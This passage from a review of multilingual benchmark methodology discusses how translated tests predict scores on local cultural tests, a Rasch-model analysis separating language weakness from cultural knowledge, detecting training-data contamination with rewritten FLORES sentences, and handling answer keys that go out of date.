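| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 7.6 points | Robust |
| Quizzes from Norway's public broadcaster | 0.85 | 4.1 points | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 points | Robust |
| Estonian exam questions, a smaller set | 0.72 | 5.9 points | Marginal |
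| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9 points | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 points | None |

The improvements are hard to compare between rows. For the Estonian school exams, model size and reading comprehension already explained 95.4% of the variation, so the translated test could add at most 4.6 points. It added about half of that. For the facts about Sweden, the 3.5-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

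A translated test seems to work best where the local test covers a similar school curriculum. The clearest failure is SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events. It is also the only test on which models write their own answers, so Thellmann and colleagues can't tell whether the local content or the format caused the failure. A multiple-choice version of the same questions would help settle this.

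The Norwegian quizzes are mostly about Norway, yet the translated test helped predict scores on them, probably because models with more general knowledge also have more knowledge of Norway. A translated test can therefore rank models well on Norwegian culture without any questions about it, but it can't measure how much knowledge of that culture each model has. Someone who has built a cultural dataset can make the same comparison with a general exam. If the dataset ranks models exactly as the exam does, it may be measuring little besides general ability.

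### Separating language from knowledge

A model that does worse in Telugu than in English may lack knowledge of Telugu culture or may be weaker in the language. *The Masked Advantage*, by Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), tries to separate these two explanations by asking 79 models both general and local questions, each in English and in one of 13 other languages. The general questions are the culturally agnostic ones from *Global MMLU*, and the local ones come mostly from exams in the countries concerned.

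The local questions may simply be harder, so raw scores on the two kinds aren't comparable. The team used a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Each model has a separate ability score for each kind of question in each language. For Telugu and Nepali, the average score was 1.22 lower in the local language than in English on general questions, but only 0.27 lower on questions about the local culture. The team calls the difference, −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95, the knowledge gap.

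If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance in Telugu or Nepali is about 31% for a general question and about 53% for a local one. Models thus seem to access knowledge of the local culture more easily in the local language, but their poor command of the language hides most of the benefit. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

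This calculation assumes that weak Telugu hurts a model equally on both kinds of question. But many of the general questions are about science and medicine, whose vocabulary may be harder in Telugu than that of festivals or local history. The general questions were also translated from English into the local language, and the local questions from the local language into English. If translation makes a question harder, it lowers local-language scores on general questions and English scores on local ones, and both effects enlarge the knowledge gap.

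Native speakers checked the English versions of the local questions, and the team kept only good translations. The general questions were less protected against translation errors, because *Global MMLU* relied on machine translation for Greek, Dutch, Polish and Nepali. The 98% is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Someone choosing a language for a chatbot needs the uncorrected result, since users get whatever answer the model gives. On local questions, Chinese and French did clearly better than English, but English did as well as or better than most of the other local languages.

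### Questions that leaked into training data

Contamination means that test items have leaked into a model's training data, so the model can repeat an answer without being able to work it out. This could also affect the results of *The Masked Advantage*. MMLU has been online in English for years, and if models have memorised some of it, their English ability on general questions will look higher than it is.

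One way to look for contamination is to write a second version of each item that keeps its form but changes its content. Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) did this in *CULTIVAR* for FLORES, a translation test whose sentences were originally written in English. They chose 200 sentences that each name at least two people, places, organisations or events, and had GPT-5.5 rewrite each one for a new setting. A sentence about a governor in Ohio might become one about a minister in Kerala. One person who knew the language and the place then checked each set of 200. The result covers 27 combinations of language and location.

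The researchers had 32 models translate both versions into English and scored the translations mainly with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The new setting changed most models' scores by less than two points. But Aya Expanse 8B lost 8.9 points and Seed-X-PPO-7B lost 9.7, even though the sentence structure had stayed the same.

Such a drop suggests that these two models had adapted too closely to FLORES, but it doesn't prove that they had memorised it. If they had, words from the original sentences should have appeared often in translations of the new ones, but only about 1% of those words did, a rate similar to that of the other models. A Chinese speaker who inspected translations of the version set in China found 21 errors each from Seed-X and Qwen3.5-9B, yet Seed-X's BLEU score was 4.6 points higher. Seed-X's higher score may reflect a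 style that the test rewards rather than greater accuracy.

The twins also separate the effect of place from that of language. Chinese sentences set in the United States scored on average 0.9 points above the originals, and those set in Singapore scored 4.3 below. Since the language was the same, the setting must have made the difference, unless the new Singaporean sentences happened to be harder in other ways. The checkers certainly differed in how many drafts they changed. One kept 193 of GPT-5.5's 200 drafts in Filipino, while another changed nearly every draft in the Hindi set about Germany.

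The models' rankings barely changed between the two tests, so Chen and colleagues' method is more useful for spotting a suspicious model than for choosing the best one. It is also harder to apply to cultural knowledge than to translation, where the sentence contains everything the model needs. If a question about weddings in Ohio is changed to ask about weddings in Kerala, the right answer changes too, and a lower score may just mean that the model knows less about Kerala. Liu and colleagues avoided that problem with BLEnD by rewording questions while keeping their answers the same.

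### When the right answer changes

Pluralis counts advice to take an e-cigarette to Singapore as unsafe. If Singapore lifted its import ban, a model that knew about the change would score lower on this item than one that didn't. Old answer keys can penalise models in this way particularly when the models can search the web for current information.

Legal benchmarks rarely record the version or date of the law behind their answers. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of questions on Thai law, includes an audit of 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Forty-four of them cite statutes in their answers, but only nine identify which version of the statute they rely on, and ten give the date on which their answers were correct. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numerical values in Norwegian law, asks for the value that a legal source sets as of a stated date, so a later change in the law doesn't make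 the answer wrong.

Norms have no official start date, but repeated surveys can show when they change. *ChronoCulture* (2026) pairs a country's answers to the same survey question from two different years. It keeps the full distribution of answers because opinion can shift without changing the majority answer. Asking a model about both years shows whether its answers reflect the change or repeat one period's view.

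Old datasets tend to stay in use. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, two sets of factual questions, passed 1,000 citations in 2024 alone, although nobody had systematically updated their answers. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes criteria for retiring a test, such as a high rate of errors, scores too high to distinguish between models, and shifts in what words or customs mean. But the field has no settled practice for when to retire, revise or add to a benchmark, as *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) points out.

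A team can estimate how much of its answer key is out of date by rechecking a sample. Suppose that after three years it asks a new group of local people 200 of its 2,000 questions, chosen at random, and the accepted answer has changed for 16. Then about 8% of the key is probably out of date, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Some of those changes will be chance differences between two small groups of annotators, so the team should also ask two groups the same few questions in the same year and see how often their answers differ.

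Correcting the answer key means that scores on the old and new versions aren't comparable. The team can publish both versions with their dates and run every model that is still available on each. Once a company has withdrawn a model, the team can only mark its saved replies against the new key, if anyone kept them.
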